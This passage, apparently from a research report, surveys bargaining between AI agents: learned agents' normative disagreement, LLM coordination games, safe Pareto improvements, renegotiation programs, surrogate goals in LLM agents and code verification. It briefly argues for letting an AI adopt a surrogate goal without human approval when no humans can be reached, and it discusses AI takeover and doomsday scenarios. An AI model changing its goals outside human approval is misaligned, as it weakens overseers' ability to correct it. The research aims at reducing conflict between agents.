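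Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It arises in lopsided games where several outcomes can each be justified by a respectable principle. It would not arise if the concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), because a fair coin toss would satisfy any impartial rule. Nor would it arise with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), since no impartial rule would select the second.

To see whether learning agents run into this trouble, the researchers trained them on four games.

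| Game | Cooperative outcomes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | One | Each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats |
| Coin Game | One | Two players on a grid score 1 for any coin and lose 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour |
| Repeated lopsided Bach or Stravinsky | Several | The game above, played many times |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Several | Two coins appear at once. Both players must step on one together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other |

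The agents learned by one of two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns, and nobody specifies a fairness rule. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat in which the developer specifies a fairness rule as a *welfare function* that scores outcomes. The agent learns to cooperate in whatever way maximises this score. It also learns how to punish, and does so when the other player appears to cheat. Some tit-for-tat agents used the utilitarian total. Others used an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty when the players' recent rewards are unequal.

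The researchers then compared self-play, between agents that trained together, with cross-play, between agents that trained separately. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed. A score of 1 meant that the pair had reached the best outcome under at least one of the welfare functions in use, so no pair lost points for favouring one idea of fairness.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the two games with several cooperative outcomes, scores with such partners fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents also failed in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, although nobody had given them conflicting rules, because separate training runs had settled on different concerts.

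In the asymmetric Coin Game, the loss for mixed pairs depended on which agent had which seat. Pairs of utilitarian tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 and pairs of inequity-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored only 0.12 in one seating, but appears to have scored 0.92 with the seats reversed. Punishment probably explains the difference. An inequity-averse rule lets the player who benefits less from the shared coins take an extra coin now and then to even things up, but a utilitarian partner counts this as cheating and retaliates. With the seats reversed, the disadvantaged player is the utilitarian, who has no reason to take extra coins. LOLA agents showed little additional loss in this game, because nearly all of them had learned roughly egalitarian behaviour.

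The experiments used small networks in toy games, and each agent knew the other's rewards exactly. The researchers also discarded runs of Bach or Stravinsky in which utilitarian training had produced egalitarian behaviour, so their groups were more uniform than a developer could expect. The results still show that methods that reliably produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can fail when there is more than one way to cooperate.

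### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was a *norm-adaptive* agent, which has a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It starts with any function on the list. If the other player seems to be following a different function, the agent draws again from its list. It punishes only behaviour that no function on the list explains.

In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. If both agents accept both concerts and each picks again at random, with even odds, after every mismatch, they lose one round on average before they match. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when the inequity-averse agent also accepted the utilitarian function. But picking again requires further rounds, so in a single dispute with a midnight deadline, or in a war,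 the agents would have to compare lists before acting.

An agent that accepts both functions can also be exploited, because it will end up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. Each developer therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list of accepted functions. The approximate long-run payoffs in the Bach or Stravinsky game are as follows.

| | Player 2's agent accepts both | Player 2's agent accepts only egalitarian |
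|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's agent accepts both** | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1's agent accepts only utilitarian** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Each developer does better with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. If both choose stubborn agents, both get nothing. This is the game of Chicken, so the developers face much the same bargaining problem that their agents were supposed to solve.

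Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering cannot remove the tradeoff. Suppose each agent plays its part in an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Player 1 can get at most 2 against an agent that plays its part in the egalitarian equilibrium, since otherwise player 1 would gain by deviating. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 1 against an agent that plays its part in the utilitarian equilibrium. Two unexploitable agents with these different rules can therefore do no better than (2, 1), and the even lottery would give both more. They can do much worse if each treats the other's rule as cheating and never stops punishing it. To do better than (2, 1), at least one agent has to be flexible enough that a partner could exploit it.

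A shared module avoids the tradeoff by putting the same single rule on both lists, provided that both agents actually use it.

### Language models in the same kind of game

More recent experiments put language models in similar games, though those described here do not give the models different welfare functions. The closest is Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, in which four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters played one another in all 12 ordered pairings, for 50 rounds per game. One of the games was a symmetric relative of Bach or Stravinsky, in which Opera yields (2, 1) and Football yields (1, 2).

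When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, which favours player A. This happened whichever model was player A, even though player B's instructions showed that it would get more from Football. Opera was also listed first, so the models may have chosen it for its position. Either way, they settled on a convention that nobody had designed, and it gave player A twice as much as player B.

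The convention may be fragile. When copies of the smallest model reasoned step by step, player B began to hold out for Football and coordination got worse. These models are also old by late-2026 standards. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played one-shot games without communicating. They did better than an equilibrium baseline in most two-player games, but in this game open-weight models did worse than the baseline. Messages do not reliably help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that GPT-4o coordinated less well with messages than without them in this kind of game, although messages helped in the prisoner's dilemma.

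Results are better in at least one related task. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two open-weight OpenAI models on a one-shot bargaining game in which players lose points by claiming the same items. The larger model mostly avoided such clashes, and both models behaved more like cooperative agents than competitive ones. But the pattern from 2021 persists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, describes language models as surprisingly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma but the reverse in coordination games.

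### Reaching a deal by offers

A module can also follow a protocol of offers instead of computing the agreement directly. The protocol may lead to the same agreement, but it reveals different information and can fail in different ways.

In *alternating offers*, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, the parties take turns to propose a split and delay is costly. Suppose each refusal shrinks the gain from a deal to a fraction δ of what it was. If *x* is the share that a proposer can expect, the responder can refuse and become the proposer, which is worth δ*x* today. The proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and keeps the rest:

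$$1-x=\delta x \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

If each round of delay reduces the 70-hour gain in the cluster dispute by 5 percent and A proposes first, A gets 35.9 hours of the gain and B gets 34.1. Adding their fallbacks brings the totals to 55.9 and 44.1 hours. As the loss per round approaches zero, the totals approach the Nash solution of 55 and 45. Alternating offers also give an agent more for being patient, which the direct formula doesn't account for. If each round of delay reduces the value of the gain by 5 percent for A and 10 percent for B, A ends up with about 68 hours.

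If the companies know each other's fallback and patience, B accepts the first offer and reveals nothing new. Otherwise, A learns something from every refusal. When B turns down 44 hours, B may be patient, have a good fallback or be bluffing, but A cannot tell which. Offers also end in deadlock if the agents' fixed demands are incompatible, as the learned agents' were. A firm deadline is another problem, because whoever makes the last offer can demand nearly the whole gain.

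Rosenschein and Zlotkin studied another protocol, *monotonic concession*, in *Rules of Encounter*. Both agents make offers at the same time. In each later round, an agent must either repeat its offer or improve it for the other side. The talks succeed when one agent's offer gives the other at least what that other agent is asking for, and they fail if neither agent concedes in a round.

The *Zeuthen strategy* determines who should concede. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

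$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{gain from own offer}-\text{gain from the other's offer}}{\text{gain from own offer}}$$

An agent's risk figure is the highest chance of failure at which holding out is still worth it, and the agent with the lower figure concedes. Suppose A asks for 80 hours, which would give A a gain of 60 and B a gain of 10. B asks for 60 hours, which would give B a gain of 50 and A a gain of 20. A's risk figure is 40/60, or 0.67, and B's is 40/50, or 0.8, so A concedes. A needs to concede just enough to make B's figure the lower one, which it does by asking for 69 hours, and then B concedes. The lower figure always belongs to the agent whose offer has the smaller product of gains, so the concessions raise the product until the agents reach the Nash solution.

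An agent needs the other side's payoffs to calculate the other side's risk figure, so the agents can't keep their payoffs private. Each agent could announce its own figure instead, but it could exaggerate. The strategy can also deadlock when the two figures are equal. In the lopsided concert game, player 1 opens with Bach and has a risk figure of (4 − 2)/4, while player 2 opens with Stravinsky and has a figure of (2 − 1)/2. Both equal one half. If each agent waits for the other to concede, the talks fail and they get (0,0), so the protocol needs a shared coin toss to decide who concedes.

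*Rational Bargaining* (2026) designs a game whose equilibrium gives the outcome selected by a version of the utilitarian rule that first puts the parties' payoffs on a common scale. It assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, as did earlier work that designed such games for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

The main advantage of offers is that two agents with different ideas of fairness can still make a deal if their minimum demands are compatible. This makes offers a sensible fallback when an agent meets one that has no module. If both agents have the same module and the same description, computing the result directly is faster and leaves less room for bluffing.

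### Approximating the Nash rule with a trained model

Some researchers have tried to build the rule into a learned system. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, published in March, trained a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, as image generators do. It produces a pair of payoffs instead of a picture. Near the end of the process, the system nudges the payoffs to reduce

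$$-\alpha\sum_i \log\big(s(u_i-d_i)+\epsilon\big)+\beta\sum_i s(d_i-u_i+\delta)+\gamma\, s(\lVert u\rVert^2-r^2)$$

The function *s* is a smooth substitute for the positive-part function, ε and δ are small constants, and α, β and γ are weights. The first term rewards a large product of gains, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The second penalises payoffs below the disagreement point, and the third penalises payoffs beyond an assumed limit on what is feasible.

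The steering worked much better than imitation. The researchers measured "Nash efficiency", the average product of the two sides' gains as a share of the product at the exact Nash solution. They tested the model on invented disputes and on two collections of human negotiations, CaSiNo (over camping supplies) and Deal or No Deal (over books, hats and balls). Every steered result gave both sides at least their disagreement payoff.

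| Data | Without steering | With steering | Equivalent shift in the cluster dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented disputes | 24.29% | 99.45% | 2.6 hours |
| CaSiNo | 5.64% | 54.24% | 23.7 hours |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.47% | 88.67% | 11.8 hours |

The last column shows why companies could still dispute a split with a high score. The exact Nash solution gives each company a gain of 35 hours, for a product of 1,225. Moving *h* hours from one company to the other lowers the product by only *h*², so a split with 99.45 percent efficiency could be 2.6 hours away from the exact solution. At the CaSiNo score, one company could gain almost 59 hours and the other about 11, and the company with the smaller gain would have good reason to reject the split.

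Even these scores are probably optimistic, because Singh and colleagues chose the system's settings by how well they scored on the test data. They set the limit *r* to 1 in every dispute, which amounts to assuming the answer, although they present the method as a way to find the Nash solution without knowing which payoffs are feasible. The network averages the two agents' descriptions before it generates anything, so only the steering step distinguishes the company with the better fallback from the one with the worse. The method also requires both agents' true disagreement points.

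For a shared module, the random start may matter more than the average error, because two agents with identical copies of the model and identical inputs could get different results unless they also use the same random numbers. The model also comes with no proof that it keeps the Nash rule's properties. Changing the units or removing an irrelevant option might alter its answer, and nobody could tell by inspecting the network.

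Using a trained generator gains little in small disputes. Singh's follow-up, *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), used disputes over three indivisible items, which can be divided in only eight ways. Checking all eight finds the exact Nash solution, which gave the two sides 1 to 3 percent more in total than the generator did. The generator came closer than the Nash solution to its other targets, including more equal payoffs. But Singh measured its fairness on the payoffs it proposed, which may not match any real division of the items.

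Checking every division gets slow because each extra item doubles the number of divisions. With more than about 17 items, or roughly 130,000 divisions, Singh estimates that checking them all takes longer than running the generator. Turning the generator's payoffs into a deal still requires a search through the same divisions.

In very large disputes, a trained model would be more useful for generating candidate deals, and the explicit rule could then choose among them. Either side could multiply the two sides' gains from each candidate to confirm that the module had picked the best one. Either could also submit a better deal if the model had not generated it.

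## What the module does about threats and failed agreement

A bargaining rule picks a deal, but two agents may still make incompatible demands. One agent may have no module, only one agent's trigger may have fired, or the modules may have worked from different figures. In the cluster dispute, the companies then lose 70 hours. In a conflict between powerful AI systems, one of them may carry out a threat.

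The module therefore needs a second procedure for failed talks, but such a procedure can reward whoever made them fail. When the demands exceed 100 hours, the obvious procedure is to cut both by the same number of hours until they total 100. The learned agents' demands of 55 and 50 would become 52.5 and 47.5, and no hours would be wasted. But company A could then demand 75 hours and get 62.5.

Research on how to avoid this consists mostly of proofs about simplified games, plus one experiment on language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates the current effort at about 2.5 full-time positions.

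### Changing only what failure costs

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a way to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing how the parties bargain. In the paper's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each parliament leaves the decision to its own commission. Each commission can either send the army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

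| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country 1 holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments don't know what the commissions will do, but they can still instruct both to raise no army, to send only the country's leader to make any demand, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. A clash between leaders actually does no harm and leaves each country with a payoff of 1. The commissions act on the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices, but where they would have gone to war, the leaders now clash instead.

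Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise, a country that secretly kept its army could invade an undefended neighbour, gaining 5 while the neighbour loses 5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term *safe Pareto improvement* for such a change, which is safe because it leaves neither country worse off, however the commissions would have played. For example, suppose each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country expects a payoff of 0.75. Under the new instruction the commissions clash just as often, but each country expects 1. The parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that they gain.

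They also don't need to agree on a fair split. A country that thinks it deserves the whole desert can sign alongside one that believes in equal shares, because the instruction doesn't determine who gets the desert.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption suits an explicit module, which works only from the payoffs, but is less safe for a learned model. For example, the language models that settled on Opera may have chosen it because it was listed first.

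The argument also has a gap, which Oesterheld later pointed out and DiGiovanni discusses in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The new instruction is better for both countries than telling the commissions to play the original game, but nothing so far shows that a parliament would prefer it to other choices, such as ordering its commission to demand the desert no matter what.

### A renegotiation program

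One way to close the gap is to add the improvement to whatever strategy an agent would otherwise have chosen, including a ruthless one. A *renegotiation program* does this. Each agent submits a program that can read the other agent's program and then follows these steps:

```
read the other agent's program
if it is not a renegotiation program:
    follow my original strategy
else:
    work out where our two original strategies lead
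    if that outcome is wasteful and both programs
    propose the same replacement:
        carry out my part of the replacement
    else:
        carry out my part of the original outcome
```

The replacement must be at least as good for both agents as the outcome it replaces.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A's original strategy is to demand a 50 percent share no matter what. B's is to demand 80 percent and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B triggers the device.

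Suppose both agents put these strategies inside renegotiation programs. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. Each program detects that the other is a renegotiation program and computes that the original strategies end in doomsday. Both propose the same replacement, in which each side attempts a takeover without doomsday devices. The agents then fight for control by less destructive means.

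This is still a conflict, and either agent may lose everything, but neither had to lower its demand to avoid the worst outcome. If B had submitted its original program, A would still have demanded 50 percent, so A's willingness to renegotiate would not have given B a better deal.

In a bargaining module, the tests and the replacement would be written in code, while the original strategies could come from the learned models. The module would then have to predict what those models would do, perhaps by running them against each other. Making that prediction is much harder than comparing two short programs.

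### Why an agent would agree to renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when each agent would choose a renegotiation program for its own benefit. Each agent in their model has beliefs, possibly wrong, about the other agents' programs and picks the program that does best given those beliefs.

To illustrate the problem, they describe two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's principal and 1 to the second's. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first principal and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may expect the other's program to give way to a firm demand, and so submit a program that always insists on its own favourite slot. Once submitted, the programs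 can read each other, but neither can change its answer.

The researchers first show that, under certain beliefs, an agent never loses by putting its strategy inside a renegotiation program. If the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes a different replacement, the agent's original strategy applies. If the proposals match, both agents do at least as well as they would have without renegotiating. Since this shows only that renegotiating is no worse, the researchers also assume that an indifferent agent renegotiates.

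The proposals still have to match, and the assistants might disagree about the replacement just as they disagreed about the slot. Each program can therefore name a *set* of acceptable replacements, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap.

In the scheduling example, suppose the first assistant accepts any replacement worth exactly 1 to the second principal and between 1 and 3 to its own. This covers slot 1, slot 3 and lotteries between them. The second assistant likewise accepts any replacement worth exactly 1 to the first principal and between 1 and 3 to its own. Both assistants accept only a replacement worth 1 to each principal, so they meet in slot 3 instead of not meeting.

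The second principal also gets 1 by accepting slot 1. The first assistant's offer therefore gives the second assistant no reason to hold out, because its principal can't get more from failed talks than from giving in. If the first assistant also accepted replacements worth more to the second principal, the second assistant would have a reason to drop slot 1 from its own set.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under their assumptions, agents will choose programs that guarantee each of them at least its worst payoff among all the Pareto-optimal outcomes, which is what it would get by giving way completely. This bound is called the *Pareto meet minimum*. They also show that agents can have beliefs that would lead them to refuse anything better, so the method cannot guarantee more in general.

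The protection the bound gives the parties depends on how bad failure would be. In the cluster dispute it adds nothing, because a company that surrenders fully gets no more than its fallback, which it gets anyway if talks fail. The bound is most valuable when failure would be worse than surrender for both sides. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the bound rules out annihilation.

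The proof depends on several conditions:

- The agents commit to their programs independently, so neither is reacting to the other's choice or trying to influence it.
- Each can read the other's program with certainty, including how it would have responded to different programs.
- Each knows all the payoffs and possible strategies.
- Each believes that the other won't bargain harder against it because it offers a fallback.
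- When a larger set of acceptable replacements would cost an agent nothing, it chooses the larger set.

DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need the first condition, though this still needs checking. The condition about bargaining harder is more troublesome, because an agent might not examine the other's program closely and might instead bargain harder against every agent that uses safe Pareto improvements.

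DiGiovanni also acknowledges a flaw in the published program. It offers the fallback to any agent that uses the same kind of program, even one that has started to bargain more aggressively, so an agent has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. The likely fix is to withdraw the offer from agents that do this. DiGiovanni expects this to be straightforward but has not yet formally confirmed that it works. The theorem is a good argument that agents could avoid the worst outcomes, but the program is not ready to copy into a module until someone confirms the fix.

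### Choosing among the improvements

Most disputes allow many safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may rank them differently. Two countries might both prefer a lottery over a disputed territory to a war, but the stronger one wants the odds to match its chance of winning the war, and the weaker one wants even odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. The sets of acceptable replacements solve it only up to the Pareto meet minimum, and the parties must still bargain over any gains beyond that.

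The programs also need a common method for picking an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the agents have no reason to fight over the method, because they can reach any outcome under any method by adjusting their sets. They compare choosing a method to agreeing on a programming language. A standardized module could fix in advance both the method and one replacement for each common kind of failure. Developers would have to agree on the replacements, but they would do so before knowing which disputes their agents would face.

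*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds more ways to build a safe Pareto improvement. One example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede. Conceding would give player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede, because swerving is always better for player 2.

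The players agree to play a *token game* first, in which they choose between symbolic moves. Binding commitments then turn each pair of moves into real actions and payments.

| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 dares in the token game, player 2 actually concedes, which produces (8, 0), and player 1 transfers 3 to player 2 as compensation. Every token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This doesn't change the players' incentives, so they should choose the same moves as before. No pair of moves leaves either player worse off than before.

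If both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and otherwise both swerve. They could agree never to crash, but daring would then carry less risk than it should, and they would dare more often. The countries in the desert example could remove the war entirely because their commissions still treated a clash as a disaster, but the players in the token game act on their own preferences, so they have to keep some chance of a real disaster.

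Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by having the players sell a security to an outsider before the game. In ordinary Chicken, where nobody can concede, every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6. The players commit that if both choose to dare, they will swerve instead, and each will pay out enough to end up with −9. These payments total 24 and go to whoever holds the security. In the game's mixed equilibrium, both dare one time in 36, so the security is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players split the price and gain a third each. This works only if players can turn the harm into payments of any size, which is plausible for companies arguing over computing time but not for states at war.

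To see how often such improvements exist, they generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. But payments tended to make the selection problem harder, because players can disagree about who should pay whom. The original approach, in which representatives get different preferences, tended to leave less to disagree about. Anyone designing a standard would have to weigh how many disputes a method covers against how easily agents could agree on its use. The random games are only a rough guide to that choice, since payoffs in real disputes aren't drawn at random.

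Some methods are also easier to compute than others. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding their kind of improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payment versions need only linear programming, which computers can do quickly.

### When protection raises demands

Making failure less harmful can leave everyone worse off. Suppose padding the cars in ordinary Chicken reduces each player's loss in a crash from 9 to 2 and changes nothing else. The table compares the mixed equilibria, in which each player dares just often enough that the other gains nothing by switching.

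| Game | Chance that each player dares | Chance that both dare | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, crash costs 9 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 2.67 |
| Padded cars, crash costs 2 | 2/5 | 4/25 | 2.20 |
| Token game with payments | 1/6 | 1/36 | 3.83 |

The padding makes no outcome worse, but the players respond by daring so much more often that both end up worse off. The token game also reduces the loss from mutual daring to 2, but it adjusts the other payoffs to match, so the players dare no more than before.

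Agents who expect to have a safe Pareto improvement may choose higher demands from the start, even though the improvement doesn't raise anyone's demands by itself. Economists call this problem moral hazard. In the doomsday example, A might demand 70 percent instead of 50 once it knows that B won't use the device. If B expects this, it has a reason not to take part.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others will take part:

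- Under *participation independence*, the agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part.
- Under *foreknowledge independence*, the agent makes the same demand as it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part.

An agent that demands 60 percent from everyone meets the first condition. It fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the other side would refuse to take part. Researchers don't yet agree whether the second condition is necessary.

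Other developers could check the first condition in a module by reading the code that sets the demand. They couldn't check the second that way, because it depends on why the developer chose that demand.

If the module replaces the original outcome of failed talks with a gentler one, it still has to calculate the split from the original fallbacks to leave the bargaining unchanged. Suppose the gentler procedure left company A with 30 cluster hours instead of 20 when talks failed. If the module's bargaining rule used the new figure, A's award would rise from 55 to 60 hours at B's expense.

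### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

Suppose a rival threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking a business unless the owner leaves the local market. The owner has an AI agent that handles such disputes, and gives it an added goal of treating the rival burning 100 dollars as just as bad as the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

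A surrogate goal leaves the rival no worse off, unlike a policy of never giving in. The owner also doesn't need to work out how strong each side's position is, as they would if they offered the rival money to go away.

The rival has no reason to switch from threatening advertisements to threatening to burn money unless the agent minds the burning more. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the surrogate threat slightly more effective for its cost. For example, the agent could respond to a threat to burn 100 dollars as it would to a threat to spend 101 dollars on advertisements. A larger difference could compensate a rival that isn't sure the agent has the surrogate goal.

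Some safety policies could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval, which is sensible in most situations. But DiGiovanni notes that the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war between AI systems had already killed everyone who could approve the change. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

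### Surrogate goals in language models

The closest thing to a working module for threats comes from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026. The researchers wanted language models to respond to threats of burning money exactly as they respond to ordinary threats. They compared four methods:

1. A *simple prompt* explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
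2. The *three-step method* splits the task into separate calls to a model. The first call detects whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for. The third responds to the rewritten text.
3. A variant of the three-step method uses a model with extra training in the rewriting step.
4. *Fine-tuning* trains a model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.

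The third call in the three-step method includes neither the surrogate threat nor any explanation of surrogate goals. Otherwise, the model might be less likely to give in because the threat is harmless, and the rival would then go back to ordinary threats. If the first two steps work perfectly, the response to a surrogate threat has to match the response to an equivalent ordinary threat.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the money it would have spent on spreading them. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

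The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all old by late 2026, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. The main measure of error was

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\left(p_s^{\text{surrogate}}-p_s^{\text{ordinary}}\right)^2\right]$$

The first probability is how often the model gives in to the surrogate threat in scenario *s* after the change, and the second is how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

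| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour where nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Changed noticeably | A little over 5% with step-by-step reasoning, over 10% without |
| Three steps | Close second | No measurable change | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | No measurable change | About 9% |

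The ranking in the second column was the same across models. Extra training for the rewriting step also worked better than the simple prompt. The GPT-3.5 results for the three-step method are weak evidence because the model refused to rewrite many threats, which left usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The last column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire threatening a house with cash inside. A model with a surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting money in general. The three-step method changes a text only if its first step detects a surrogate threat, so any real change in these scenarios must start with a false detection. While developing their prompts, the researchers also found that some models took "burning money" to mean wasting it and gave in to pointless threats. The final detection prompt therefore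 asks separately whether the threat is coercive, whether it involves burning banknotes and whether the banknotes belong to the person making the threat.

The researchers also tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found a similar pattern of side effects. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the scores. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not hurt GPT-4. The researchers favour the three-step method, which was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

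The experiment shows that a developer can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike. It doesn't show that a rival would switch to the harmless kind, because no rival took part. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to write long instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour before the experiment.

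The three-step method is also only partly explicit. Written code fixes the order of the calls and what each one receives, but a learned model does the detecting, rewriting and responding. Another developer could read the code and confirm that the last call never receives the surrogate threat, but could not tell from the code whether the agent will give in.

A full bargaining module would replace the last call with a written rule, such as one that compares what the agent would lose by giving in with the likely harm from the threat. The rewriting step would be harder to replace because it requires judging what harm the rival could have done with the money it threatens to burn. In the 101 scenarios, each surrogate threat has an obvious ordinary counterpart, and the agent can only give in or refuse. Real threats can be less clear-cut. For example, a business owner could answer hostile advertisements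 with favourable ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

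## Checking that the module really decides

Suppose company B tells company A that its agent has the standard module. Before relying on this, company A may want to check four things:

- The module's code has the properties its developer describes, such as never accepting a deal worse than the fallback.
- B's agent is running that code and not an altered copy.
- The figures that go into the module are true.
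- B's agent carries out what the module decides.

An explicit module helps most with verifying the code's properties and which code is running, because people can prove things about a short program and compare a running copy with a published one. It does little about false figures, since a correct formula gives the wrong award if B misstates its fallback. The module's code also doesn't ensure that the rest of the agent acts on its result.

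The strategic argument for these checks rests on theorems about simple games. Researchers have built tools for most of the checks and measured the overhead of some, but only on other kinds of software.

### Why checking changes the game

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program, and each program reads the other before it chooses a move. Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004, though *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the best-known example back to a 1984 paper by McAfee. It uses a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma:

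| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without programs, each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Now suppose both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". The programs match, so both players cooperate and get 2. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects, and player 1 gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once.

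Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Whole AI agents from different developers would never match, since they have different networks and serve different principals.

A shared module makes matching practical because the agents need to compare only the module. Each agent could follow the rule "if the other agent runs the standard module, settle by the module's result, and otherwise bargain some other way". For the copies to match, the companies' fallbacks must be supplied as data rather than written into the code. The standard would also need a list of accepted versions, because otherwise a routine update by one developer would end the match.

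Programs can also cooperate when their code doesn't match. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, but its behaviour against a copy of itself looks circular, because each copy must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates.

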